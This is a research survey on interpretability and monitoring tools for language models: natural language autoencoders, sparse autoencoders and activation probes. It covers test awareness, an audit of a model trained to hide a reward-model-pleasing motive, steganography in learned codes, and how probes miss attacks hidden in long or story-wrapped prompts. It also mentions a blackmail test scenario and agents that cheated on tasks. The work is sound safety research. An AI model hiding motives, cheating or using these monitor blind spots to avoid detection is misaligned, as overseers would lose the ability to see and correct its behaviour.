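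As a control, they ran the same procedure on 50 transcripts of real coding work. It flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations, so they treated about 5% as the noise level. The share of flagged transcripts exceeded that level on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic reports 16% for a test of destructive coding actions and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, compared with less than 1% for ordinary use of Claude's website.

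As expected, the measure also rose when the researchers pushed the model's activations toward test awareness and fell when they pushed them the other way. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic, which was expected to lower the measure, did so or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations, though several of the drops were small enough to be noise.

These percentages don't measure how strongly a model suspects a test, as the researchers acknowledge. If each of the 50 descriptions had the same independent chance of a flag, 26% would correspond to a flag on roughly one description in 170. Sampling can also miss the relevant moment. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly stated its suspicion. The suspicious passage was a small part of a response of several thousand tokens, and even descriptions of the neighbouring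 tokens didn't mention it.

Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but doubt that this state must be a belief about being tested. A model that represented only "this prompt looks artificial" or "this is in benchmark format" would produce the same pattern.

### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

An auditing game is a more demanding test because its answer is known. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which described 52 preferences of the reward models that score AI systems during training. They then taught it to satisfy 47 of these preferences while hiding its reason. The resulting habits look unrelated, such as adding chocolate to recipes and not recommending doctors. An AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the motive behind them.

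Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without one, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then ran the NLA on the reply. Some of the resulting descriptions mentioned "known reward model biases" or something similar.

The comparison with SAEs is informative because both tools were trained on the same kind of generic data, at the same layer. The SAE's dictionary had entries for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but apparently none for the idea that connects them. An SAE can only detect concepts that have an entry, and the fictitious study never appeared in the SAE's training data. SAEs did not reliably improve the agents' results in any setting.

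It didn't appear in the NLA's training data either, but the verbaliser started as a copy of the audited model, which had already learned the documents' contents. The words about reward models could therefore have come from the activation or from what the verbaliser already knew. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as drawing out the model's latent knowledge, which fits both explanations. The difference may not matter to an auditor, but it does matter to anyone using the text as a record of what a particular activation contained. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li et al., 2025) investigates this question for verbalisers in general.

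The audit's results also depended on the layer. An NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the same model produced text that mentioned specific biases but not reward models. NLAs didn't help the agents find significantly more of the individual habits. They also added nothing when agents could search the collection of documents that contained the fictitious study, because searching was enough.

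Other researchers have tested NLAs on models trained to hint at a secret word without ever writing it. Text inversion can't copy a word that isn't in the text, though the word might be guessable from the hints. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs trained on four base models to twelve copies fine-tuned in this way. The descriptions contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtracted the original model's activations from those of the fine-tuned copy and verbalised the difference. This recovered the word for most of their test models.

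### How often the descriptions are wrong

NLA descriptions often contain confabulations, fluent statements that are false. Some are easy to catch because they concern the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations into claims and check each against that text.

| Type of claim | Example | Share supported by the text |
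| --- | --- | --- |
| Theme | The passage concerns records of Korea's Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Named person, place or work | The passage mentions someone called Jungjong | 28% |
| Specific detail | An alleged quotation | 24% |

Most false claims were related to the subject. For instance, a description might name a real Korean chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, and deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Both patterns were too noisy to use for judging a single claim. The researchers advise reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by another method.

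On tests with known answers, descriptions became more informative during training, though on one classification test Opus 4.6 improved only from 83% to 86%. The rate of false claims stayed about the same, and the quality of the writing declined.

Confabulations about the model's own reasoning would be more worrying, because there is no text to check them against. If a model gets 24% of specific details right when describing a document, there is little reason to trust the specific details it gives about its reasoning.

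In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) argues that training encourages this because the score never requires a description to rule out a competing one. To test this, Denamganaï used a released NLA's reconstructor as a very sympathetic reader. It turned each candidate description into a vector and picked the one closest to the real activation. The correct description beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. Against fluent rivals that changed a single claim to something false, it won 60.2% of the time, with 35 test cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. One weakness is that the experiment treats the verbaliser's own description as the true one. Many claims in these descriptions are false, so some of the "true" versions probably contained errors too, which would bring the results closer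 to chance.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) tries to reduce the errors with preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs.

### Starting from false statements

The warm start uses Claude's guesses, and researchers who reran Anthropic's released code on Qwen2.5-7B tested what happens if those guesses are bad. They used 20,000 documents instead of 100,000, and their ordinary NLA reached an FVE of 0.70, slightly below the released version's.

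They began by adding irrelevant content to Claude's summaries. First they ended every summary with Cato the Elder's demand that Carthage be destroyed, and the verbaliser learned to end its descriptions the same way. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 steps, about an eighth of the run. The sentence took up part of the 150 tokens without helping the reconstructor. Then Claude worked a love of Carthage into the summaries, which was harder to separate from the content. After 200 steps, only 0.6% of descriptions still mentioned the city.

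In the main experiment, the researchers prompted Claude to write statements that were related to the text but entirely false. For an advertisement about Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. The researchers trained a second NLA on these summaries and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the claims both versions made on 1,000 new texts.

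| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Final FVE | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two versions ended up almost equally good at reconstruction, although one made about eleven times as many plausible claims, meaning claims that are factually true of the text. A user therefore can't judge from FVE whether descriptions are true. Reinforcement learning also made the ordinary version less truthful, whereas Anthropic found a roughly constant rate of false claims for its own models.

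The researchers offer two possible explanations. One is that a few true fragments provide most of the information needed for reconstruction. Even when told to lie, Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and earlier work had found that the final paragraph of a description, which covers the last token, matters far more for reconstruction than the others. When they trained an NLA on only the last paragraph of each summary, it reached 0.67. The other explanation is that the false statements still depend systematically on the text. If Claude tends to write one kind of falsehood about textile workshops and another about squat machines, the reconstructor can learn which kind goes with which subject.

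This was a small test, on one small and fairly old model, with a fifth of the usual data. Even its ordinary NLA was much less truthful than the NLA for Opus 4.6, though the Opus NLA had a lower FVE (0.61). A larger model might resist a false start better. The penalty may also matter, because it ties the verbaliser to its warm-start writing and so would pull it toward false statements after a false start.

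### Can the text reveal unspoken reasoning?

Safety researchers most want descriptions to show reasoning that a model never writes down. One group tested whether they do by giving three open models about 900 competition math problems and requiring an immediate answer. The group then read the NLA's description of the last activation before the answer.

Gemma-3-27B, one of the better performers, solved 45 of the 123 easiest problems. Before its correct answers, the description mentioned the answer 84% of the time but singled it out from other candidates only 42% of the time. About 16% of these descriptions resembled a coherent line of reasoning. Before its 78 wrong answers, only one description resembled coherent reasoning, and none singled out the answer the model was about to give.

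One description mentioned a special class of numbers called pseudoprimes, which seemed to explain the model's wrong answer, the smallest pseudoprime of a particular type. When the researchers edited the mistake out of the description and steered the model with the difference, it gave the right answer. But Claude Opus could guess the same mistake from the problem and the wrong answer alone, and a steering vector made from a different problem also corrected the answer 17% of the time.

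They also asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to invent NLA-style descriptions from the problem statements alone. The best of ten gave as accurate a reconstruction of the activation as the real description did. A verbaliser could therefore plausibly recover the problem from the activation and then make up a suitable solution, much as an oracle can by text inversion. Models of this size may also do little reasoning before they answer, in which case even a perfect description would contain little reasoning.

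Bowkis and Africa (2026), in *Eliciting hidden knowledge from monitors with NLAs*, looked for unspoken judgements instead. They gave open models transcripts of AI agents, some of which had cheated on their tasks, and asked whether the agent had cheated. A simple classifier trained on the NLA's description of the model's activations at its answer usually detected cheating better than the answer did, so the activations contained evidence that the answer didn't reflect. The model's written reasoning was a better source of that evidence than the NLA descriptions, and probes did best overall. Descriptions taken from arbitrary points in the transcript could be almost the same for a cheating run and an honest run, because both described the format of some command-line output.

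### Hidden content in readable text

Readable text can also carry information that a reader won't notice. If a description has 20 places where either of two words would give the same meaning, the choice of words can encode 20 bits, enough to distinguish about a million messages. Hiding information in this way is called steganography. A verbaliser and reconstructor trained together could learn such a code without anyone intending it, because it would improve the score.

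Cunningham produced the effect in a toy experiment for a research agenda called Distilled Representations. An autoencoder had to compress strings of binary digits into half as many real numbers. Training rewarded accurate reconstruction, and also rewarded each number for being close to the digit in the same position, so the digits in the second half of the string had no number assigned to them.

The autoencoder encoded the second half in small variations in the code's values. For example, using made-up values, 1.02 could stand for a 1 in the first half and a 1 in the second, while 0.98 could stand for a 1 and a 0. Someone who knew the intended code would read both as 1 and have no reason to suspect they held anything else.

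Cunningham's remedy relies on separately trained autoencoders hiding information in different ways. The experiment trained eight autoencoders, froze their decoders, and then trained a new encoder whose output went to a randomly chosen decoder for each batch. All eight decoders used the same code for the first half of the string, because training had specified it, but each used its own code for the second half. The new encoder quickly learned to transmit the first half but mostly failed to transmit the second, where its error was about the same as always guessing 0.5, or worse. The method still worked when training specified the intended code for fewer than 2% of strings.

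This method removes the hidden information from the code instead of making it readable, and total reconstruction gets worse. Cunningham also reports that several configurations failed, for instance when the encoders were too weak, and that training many autoencoders takes a lot of compute. A more basic risk is that separate autoencoders might learn the same hidden convention, which shuffling the decoders would not remove.

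Researchers have used an easier test for NLAs: they rewrite the description and check whether the reconstruction gets worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. FVE fell only slightly each time, and the drop didn't grow during training. Denamganaï had an unrelated model reword descriptions without changing their meaning. The resulting shift was only 2.1% of the distance to a description of a different activation. Both results suggest that little information is hidden in the wording of these NLAs' descriptions, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that enough training pressure would eventually lead to steganography.

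A rewriting test can't detect the kind of code that may have developed in the Qwen experiment. If a false statement about Portuguese fishing villages leads the reconstructor to infer that the text is about textiles, a French translation will work just as well, because it keeps the statement's meaning. A reader of either version still wouldn't learn that the text is about textiles. Shuffling reconstructors might not remove the code either. If all the NLAs began from the same false summaries, they would probably share the same conventions, and Cunningham's remedy can't handle that case.

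## Does accurate reconstruction preserve the information that matters?

SAEs and natural language autoencoders both learn by rebuilding activations, and researchers usually report how well they do it as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

Here x is the activation, x̂ the reconstruction and x̄ the average activation. A perfect reconstruction has an FVE of 1, and guessing the average every time gives 0. The NLA that started from false summaries reached an FVE of 0.68, although its text contained almost no true claims. FVE can also be high when a code has lost the one fact somebody needed.

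### A large direction and a small one

Suppose an activation consists of two independent numbers. The first has variance 100 and reflects the topic of the text. The second has variance 0.1 and is positive when the user is planning something harmful and negative otherwise. A code that keeps only the first number explains 100/100.1 = 99.9% of the variance but contains no information about whether the user is planning harm. Keeping only the second number preserves that information completely, though it explains just 0.1% of the variance.

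Giving the compressor more bits doesn't help preserve the second number until the first is stored almost exactly. If both numbers are normally distributed, the code with the least squared error uses no bits on the second until the error on the first has fallen to 0.1. That takes ½·log₂(100/0.1) ≈ 5 bits, and the FVE is then 0.998. The SAEs and NLAs in the last two sections had FVEs between about 0.6 and 0.93. An information bottleneck with the warning sign as Y would never store the first number.

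Rare features, like small ones, can be lost with little effect on reconstruction accuracy. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial activations from known features. Each activation had 100 numbers and was the sum of about 20 features out of a possible 3,200, some common and some very rare. They trained four kinds of SAE with the correct dictionary size and sparsity, and all four explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the true features, but the other three recovered only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. In this set-up, a feature present in one activation in 100,000 accounts for about one two-millionth of the variance, so learning it barely improves an SAE's reconstruction. The features a monitor needs to detect may well be that rare.

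Rarity wasn't the only reason the SAEs missed features. When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three SAEs recovered almost none while still explaining about 67% of the variance.

### Scoring a code in other ways

Researchers also score a code by how much the model's output changes when the reconstruction replaces the original activations, or by how well a detector works when given only the code. Each score misses different kinds of information loss.

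| What one measures | Formula | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error on the activation | E‖x − x̂‖², or FVE | Which directions the error falls on |
| Change in the model's output | E[D(p(next token, given x) ‖ p(next token, given x̂))] | Anything the model represents but doesn't use in its output on the test text |
| Performance of a detector on the code | AUC = P(s(t₊) > s(t₋)) | Every property that has no detector |

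To measure the change in output, replace the activation with its reconstruction and run the remaining layers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D then compares the original and new predictions for the next token. Some researchers report the increase in prediction loss instead. In the detector formula, s is the detector's score, t₊ is the code of a random positive example, and t₋ is the code of a random negative one. AUC is the chance that the detector scores the positive example higher, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

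In the two-number example, the code that keeps only the first number has an FVE of 99.9% and an AUC of 0.5 for the warning sign. The change in output depends on how the model uses the sign. If the model represents the sign but doesn't act on it in the test text, the output doesn't change. If it acts on the sign at one token in 10,000, and the reconstruction changes the prediction there by 3 bits, the average change is 0.0003 bits, which is too small to notice.

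### Putting the reconstruction back into the model

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, did this with GPT-4, OpenAI's largest public model at the time, and an SAE with 16 million entries. The usual score was the fraction of loss recovered:

(L₀ − L̂) / (L₀ − L)

L is the model's normal prediction loss, L̂ is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and L₀ is its loss when zeros replace the activation. The SAE scored 98.2%.

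The score of 98.2% is less impressive than it sounds because L₀ is a very weak baseline. Zeroing the activation removes nearly everything the model has computed up to that layer. If a model's loss were normally 2 bits per token and rose to 12 with zeros (made-up figures), a score of 98.2% would mean a loss of 2.18 bits, which is much worse for a language model. Gao and colleagues therefore also expressed the same result as the amount of training a model would need to reach that loss, which was 10% of the computing power that OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-4.

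Within one family of SAEs, squared error tracks the change in the model's output fairly well. When Gao and colleagues varied only the dictionary size, the two fell together along a smooth curve. This relationship did not hold when they changed the number of active entries after training.

A detector such as a linear probe may fail on reconstructed activations even when they barely change the model's output. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which internal features produce a probe's score and which drive the text that the model writes. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, two small open models, the two sets of features mostly didn't overlap. A compressed code could therefore keep the features that drive the model's next word and drop the ones that produce the probe's score.

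### Choosing directions by their effect on the output

Engineers who shrink language models have a similar problem. They project the activations entering a layer onto fewer directions, and the standard method, singular value decomposition (SVD), keeps the directions with the most variance. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Beyond Variance*, instead choose the projection P that minimises

E[(gᵀ(x − Px))²]

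where g is the gradient of the model's loss, meaning how much the loss changes per unit of change in each number of the activation. They call the method Fisher-aligned, after the Fisher information matrix E[ggᵀ], which measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in each direction.

In the two-number example, suppose one unit of the first number typically changes the loss by 0.01, up or down, and one unit of the second changes it by 3. Dropping the first number then adds 0.01² × 100 = 0.01 to this objective, and dropping the second adds 3² × 0.1 = 0.9, so minimizing it means keeping the second number.

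They tested the method on Mistral-7B, an open model, keeping half of the directions. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Original model | Highest variance (SVD) | Fisher-aligned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 62.3 | 51.5 | 57.8 |
| LAMA, filling in missing facts | 54.1 | 42.8 | 50.4 |
| BLiMP, judging grammar | 84.5 | 82.3 | 83.1 |

SVD lowered scores by about 11 points on each test of knowledge and 2 on grammar. Shihab and colleagues infer that grammar lies mostly in high-variance directions and many facts in low-variance ones. The loss was largest for birth and death dates, where accuracy was 32.1% with SVD and 48.5% with the Fisher-aligned method.

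About half of the gain on MMLU came from using gradients at all, since a simpler method that weights each number by its gradient reached 54.8. Even without compression, Mistral-7B beat the larger Llama-2-13B, which scored 58.1, by four points. That head start mostly explains why the compressed Mistral-7B matches Llama-2-13B, which Shihab and colleagues credit to compression.

The procedure for finding P is also hard to reconcile with the objective. It ranks directions by the covariance between activations and gradients. In the two-number example, if the sign of the gradient is unrelated to the activation, this covariance is zero for both numbers, so the procedure can't distinguish them, although the objective does.

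For monitoring, the bigger problem is that the method selects directions only by their effect on the loss. If the model represents a warning sign without using it, the gradient in that direction is zero, and the method drops it. The selection also depends on the choice of text. The selected directions overlapped by more than 85% between ordinary text collections, but by less than 60% when Shihab and colleagues used false statements instead.

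### Training detectors on SAE codes

An SAE can't add information about harm, but it could make that information easier to use, especially with little training data, because a detector would only have to choose a few meaningful entries instead of weighing thousands of numbers.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They took Gemma-2-9B's activation at the last token of each text. They built each SAE detector by picking the 16 or 128 entries whose scores differed most between positive and negative examples and fitting a simple classifier to them. They compared these detectors with five standard methods applied to the raw activation.

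With so many methods and tasks, some SAE detector will win somewhere by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore simulated a practitioner who tries every method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and then evaluates it on test data. They compared the results with and without SAE detectors among the options. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE detector for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAE detectors didn't help on average when training examples were scarce or when one class was rare. In a direct comparison with as many as half of the labels flipped, SAE detectors did no better than ordinary logistic regression.

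They also did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. In a task that involved spotting the phrase "living room", a single SAE entry that seemed to represent living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after the sentences were translated into French. The entry did not respond to the French phrase at all, so its label was too broad.

An earlier Anthropic study found a small advantage for SAE detectors on one dataset, using each entry's highest score across the whole text instead of its score at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues applied this method to 60 of their datasets, SAE detectors beat the last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. The figure fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use the whole text, through a probe that learns how to weight the tokens.

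Newer SAEs haven't helped much. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight upward trend that wasn't statistically significant. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same team concludes that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) found that a more recent dictionary method performed about as well as the strongest SAEs on the same 113 tasks.

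Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar test in 2025 on detecting harmful intent in prompts to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They used 4,046 training examples and 3,850 test examples from other sources. The test prompts included jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to comply with harmful requests) that were absent from training. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as requests for synonyms of the words in a dangerous request.

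A linear probe on the activation was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE entry could fit the training data. About 20 entries together could, and they also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but they did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar ones. The researchers had expected the SAE entries to do better there, because a few meaningful entries should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

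Their most useful result for judging FVE comes from a linear probe trained on the SAE's full reconstruction. This probe could use every active entry, so the limit on the number of entries can't explain its errors. It still did worse than the probe on the original activation, so the variance the SAE dropped included some usable information about harmful intent. The size of the loss is less clear, since Smith and colleagues call it significant in their summary and slight in their discussion.

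### Can training target what detectors need?

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves that squared error and sparsity together don't determine which detectors survive compression. The simplest case has two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). One reconstruction changes only the first, to (1.5, 0), and another changes only the second, to (0, 1.5). Both have a squared error of 0.25 and one active entry per activation. But refitting linear detectors on the first reconstruction changes only the predictions of the detector for the first activation, and refitting them on the second changes only those of the detector for the second activation.

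Deshpande's remedy is to train the SAE on a second error as well, the difference between a linear detector's predictions from the activation and its predictions after refitting on the reconstruction. To see what this changes, take a simpler kind of code that keeps a fixed number of directions. If a direction has variance s, dropping it adds s to the squared error but adds

(s / (s + λ))²

to the detector error, where λ is a penalty that stops the detector from using very large weights. With λ = 0.01, losing the first number in the two-number example costs 0.9998 and losing the second costs 0.83. Squared error treats the second as a thousand times less important.

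The order stays the same, however. If all detectors count equally, losing the direction with more variance always does more damage, so a code with room for one number still keeps the topic and drops the warning sign. To reverse this, someone has to weight detectors that depend on the second number more than 1.21 times as heavily in this case, which, as with the information bottleneck, means saying in advance what matters.

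Deshpande then trained three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 without favouring any target. The two SAEs in each pair had nearly identical squared error, but the one with the extra training term had 10.6% to 11.4% less detector error. About two-thirds of randomly chosen detectors did noticeably better with that SAE, and about 9% did noticeably worse.

The new SAE didn't improve all the other scores. When its reconstructions replaced the activations, GPT-2's predictions on ordinary web text were slightly closer to normal than with the ordinary SAE. But on a test of choosing which of two names correctly finishes a sentence, GPT-2's accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 points lower than with the ordinary SAE. In a similar pair of SAEs trained on another small model, detectors limited to five entries did slightly worse with the new kind. Deshpande concludes that preserving detectors, preserving the model's behaviour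 and isolating concepts in single entries are separate properties. The evidence comes from small models and few training runs.

### Finding concepts that nobody named

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who had worked on SAE-based methods, objected that DeepMind's experiment doesn't test the main claims about SAEs. Marks argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into concepts people understand might not produce better detectors than an ordinary probe, because the probe learns from labelled examples of exactly what it has to detect. Marks would rather test cases where people use their understanding of the SAE's entries, for instance by removing those that reflect an irrelevant cue.

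One of the DeepMind researchers replied that harmful intent is something people care about, and that such a wide gap suggests the SAE lacks the right concept. Another commenter suggested that the SAE may instead have learned the model's own concept of harm, which differs slightly from the benchmark's. One could check this by using the SAE to predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse, instead of the labels people gave the prompts.

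Both sides agreed that SAEs can suggest hypotheses. For example, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best SAE entries for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, which they doubt they would have noticed with linear probes alone. They removed the cue before the main experiment, which probably helped the linear probe too.

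Kantamneni and colleagues found an entry that responded to ungrammatical sentences, but its responses often didn't match the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. They had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed from about 25% of the labels. On the mislabelled sentences, the single entry did considerably better than an ordinary classifier trained on the dataset. Using another entry, which responded to punctuation, they found that AI-written texts in a different dataset tended to end with a full stop and human-written ones with a space.

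However, Kantamneni and colleagues could find both problems without an SAE, by looking at which texts an ordinary classifier responded to most strongly. An SAE does have the advantage of many separately labelled entries, whereas a classifier gives only one direction.

Korznikov and colleagues also question whether plausible entries reflect the model's own concepts. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with dictionary directions frozen at random values. In one comparison, the best single entry for each task reached an accuracy of 0.70 in both the random dictionary and a fully trained one. With 73,728 entries, some will match almost any concept by chance. The random dictionaries were clearly worse at reconstruction (FVE of 0.58 against 0.85) and at targeted edits of facts the model states.

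A second version let the directions move, as long as their cosine similarity with their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or above. It came close to the trained SAEs on every test, with an FVE of 0.79. But it is a weaker control than it sounds, because these SAEs could still learn. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to a random vector can also have a cosine of about 0.6 with a real feature.

Discovering a concept also depends on it having an entry, and the hidden motive in the previous section's audit apparently had none. If real networks resemble the artificial activations, rare concepts are the most likely to be missing, and people are also least likely to have named them.

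## How much can a monitor discard when its target is known?

In the two-number example, a monitor that detects only planned harm can discard the number that reflects the topic, which carries 99.9% of the variance, without making more errors. Real targets are more complicated, but the same reasoning applies, so a monitor can discard most of the activation once its target is known.

### One number per activation

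A linear probe turns an activation h into a single score:

s = w·h + b

Here w holds one learned weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. For Qwen3-8B, the score replaces 4,096 numbers. In the two-number example, the weights (0, 1) and b = 0 give a positive score exactly when the user is planning harm.

The ideal score for a yes-or-no target Y is the probability of "yes" given the activation, or any one-to-one function of it. The convenient choice is the log-odds:

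ℓ(h) = log [P(Y=1|h) / P(Y=0|h)] = log [p(h|Y=1) / p(h|Y=0)] + log [P(Y=1) / P(Y=0)]

A probability of 0.5 gives log-odds of 0, and 0.9 gives 2.2 in natural-log units. No detector that reads only h can beat a threshold on the log-odds ℓ(h). The last term depends only on the base rate, not on the activation. If half of the training examples are harmful but only one real conversation in 1,000 is, the bias b should drop by 6.9 and the weights should stay the same.

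A linear probe reaches this ideal only if the first term is itself a weighted sum of the numbers in h. The textbook case is when activations follow a normal distribution in both classes, with different means μ₁ and μ₀ but the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how the numbers vary together. The squared terms then cancel, and the ideal weights are

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

If the classes differ in spread instead, the squared terms remain in the log-odds. Suppose one number h averages zero in both classes but has variance 1 in harmless texts and 4 in harmful ones. With equally common classes, the log-odds are 0.375h² − 0.69, so large positive and large negative values both indicate harmful text. A linear probe on h has an AUC of 0.5, while a small neural network could learn this quadratic function.

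Ordinary probe training minimises the logarithmic loss, which pushes the probe's score s as close to the true log-odds ℓ(h) as the form of the probe allows. Nobody knows ℓ(h) for real activations, so researchers judge linear probes by comparing them with other detectors.

### One score per text

A text has one activation per token, but a monitor usually must classify the text as a whole. Pooling the per-token scores is a second round of compression, and it can lose a short signal completely.

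Suppose a probe gives ordinary tokens a score of −1 and the tokens of a harmful request a score of 4. The request is 10 tokens long, and the monitor flags any text whose pooled score is above 0. The last column shows a harmless text in which one token happens to score 4.

| Pooling method | Request in 20 tokens | Request in 1,000 tokens | Request in 100,000 tokens | 1,000 harmless tokens, one stray |
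| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 1.5 | −0.95 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Learned weighting | 3.76 | −0.16 | −0.99 | −0.90 |
| Maximum | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Highest mean of any 10 tokens in a row | 4 | 4 | 4 | −0.5 |

The mean misses the request once the text reaches 50 tokens. Learned weighting, also called attention pooling, trains a second set of weights that determines how much each token counts. In the table, high-scoring tokens count 20 times as much as ordinary ones, which raises the limit from 50 tokens to 810 but doesn't remove it.

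With the maximum, harmless tokens never dilute the request's score, but a single stray token can cause a false alarm. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores 4 by accident, the maximum flags about 1% of harmless 1,000-token texts and nearly every harmless million-token text. The 10-token window avoids both problems here, but it would miss a request that is only two tokens long or whose tokens are scattered through the text.

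The best pooling method depends on how the evidence is spread. If every token independently carries some, the ideal is to add up the tokens' log-likelihood ratios, the first term of ℓ(h). If exactly one token carries it and could be anywhere among n tokens, the ideal is

log [(1/n)·Σ exp(sⱼ)]

where sⱼ is the log-likelihood ratio of token j. When one token dominates, this is roughly the maximum minus log n. A text 1,000 times longer therefore needs a threshold on the maximum that is 6.9 higher. A maximum with a threshold tuned on short texts will raise too many alarms on long ones.

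McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared six pooling methods for probes that read one layer of Llama-3.3-70B. The probes were meant to detect conversations in which a mistake could do serious damage, such as requests for medical advice. The researchers trained them on texts written by GPT-4o and tested them on six outside datasets, which GPT-4o also labelled. The mean and two kinds of weighted average did best, while the last token's score alone did consistently poorly. The researchers think this is because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. On one medical dataset the maximum did nearly as well as the best methods, perhaps because particular words indicated high stakes.

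Dilution appeared even in a short prompt. When the researchers put a request for a Barcelona itinerary before a request for instructions on harassing people, the probe's score fell. A prompt about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors scored high until they deleted the word "emergency".

The probe for high-stakes conversations had an average AUC above 0.91 across the test sets. This was similar to that of medium-sized language models used as monitors, and the probe used about a millionth of the computation, not counting what was needed to produce the activations. At a threshold that flags 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model 55%. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the intended setting improved the probes markedly.

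### Finding an attack in a million tokens

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes on much longer texts. The probes read a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the probes only on short prompts, because activations for million-token texts didn't fit in the processors' memory and training on them cost 22 times as much. For testing, they hid attack requests before, after or between whole codebases. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

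| Detector | Attacks missed in long texts | False alarms on long harmless texts | Attacks missed in short prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% |
| Learned weighting | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Linear probe, peak of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 11.4% |
| Sum of 20 separate maxima | 0.0% | 82.1% | 9.5% |
| Learned weighting inside 10-token windows, highest window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% |
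| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked to classify the prompt | 13.4% | 0.2% | 16.0% |

These results match the toy example. The mean missed almost every attack, the maxima flagged most harmless texts, and the windows avoided both failures without training on long texts. Kramár and colleagues chose the window probe for their later experiments.

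The window probe missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story, while Flash missed 21%. The probe also missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns, while Flash missed 14%.

Kramár and colleagues combine nine error rates into one score, weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. Flash scored 2.04%, Pro 2.21% and the window probe 2.64%. They write that a variant of the window probe beat all the language models, but that variant scored 2.50%, worse than both Flash and Pro. They also give the weight for missed attacks as 5, but the published scores match a weight of 2. With a weight of 5, Flash would still lead, at about 3.1% against 4.2% for the window probe. The differences among the best probes are not statistically significant.

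Probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model classifier. Google has since deployed probes against cyberattack requests in public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues report that these findings informed the design.

### Letting a cheap probe decide what a larger model reads

When attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most flags false. Suppose 100 of a million short prompts are attacks. The window probe's error rates imply that it would catch 91 of them and also flag about 7,000 harmless prompts, so only about 1% of its flags would be attacks.

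A cascade passes such cases to a monitor that uses more compute. If Flash processed only the flagged prompts, which are 0.7% of the traffic, and its mistakes were unrelated to the probe's, about 84 attacks and 21 harmless prompts would remain. The two probably make some of the same mistakes, so the real result would be worse.

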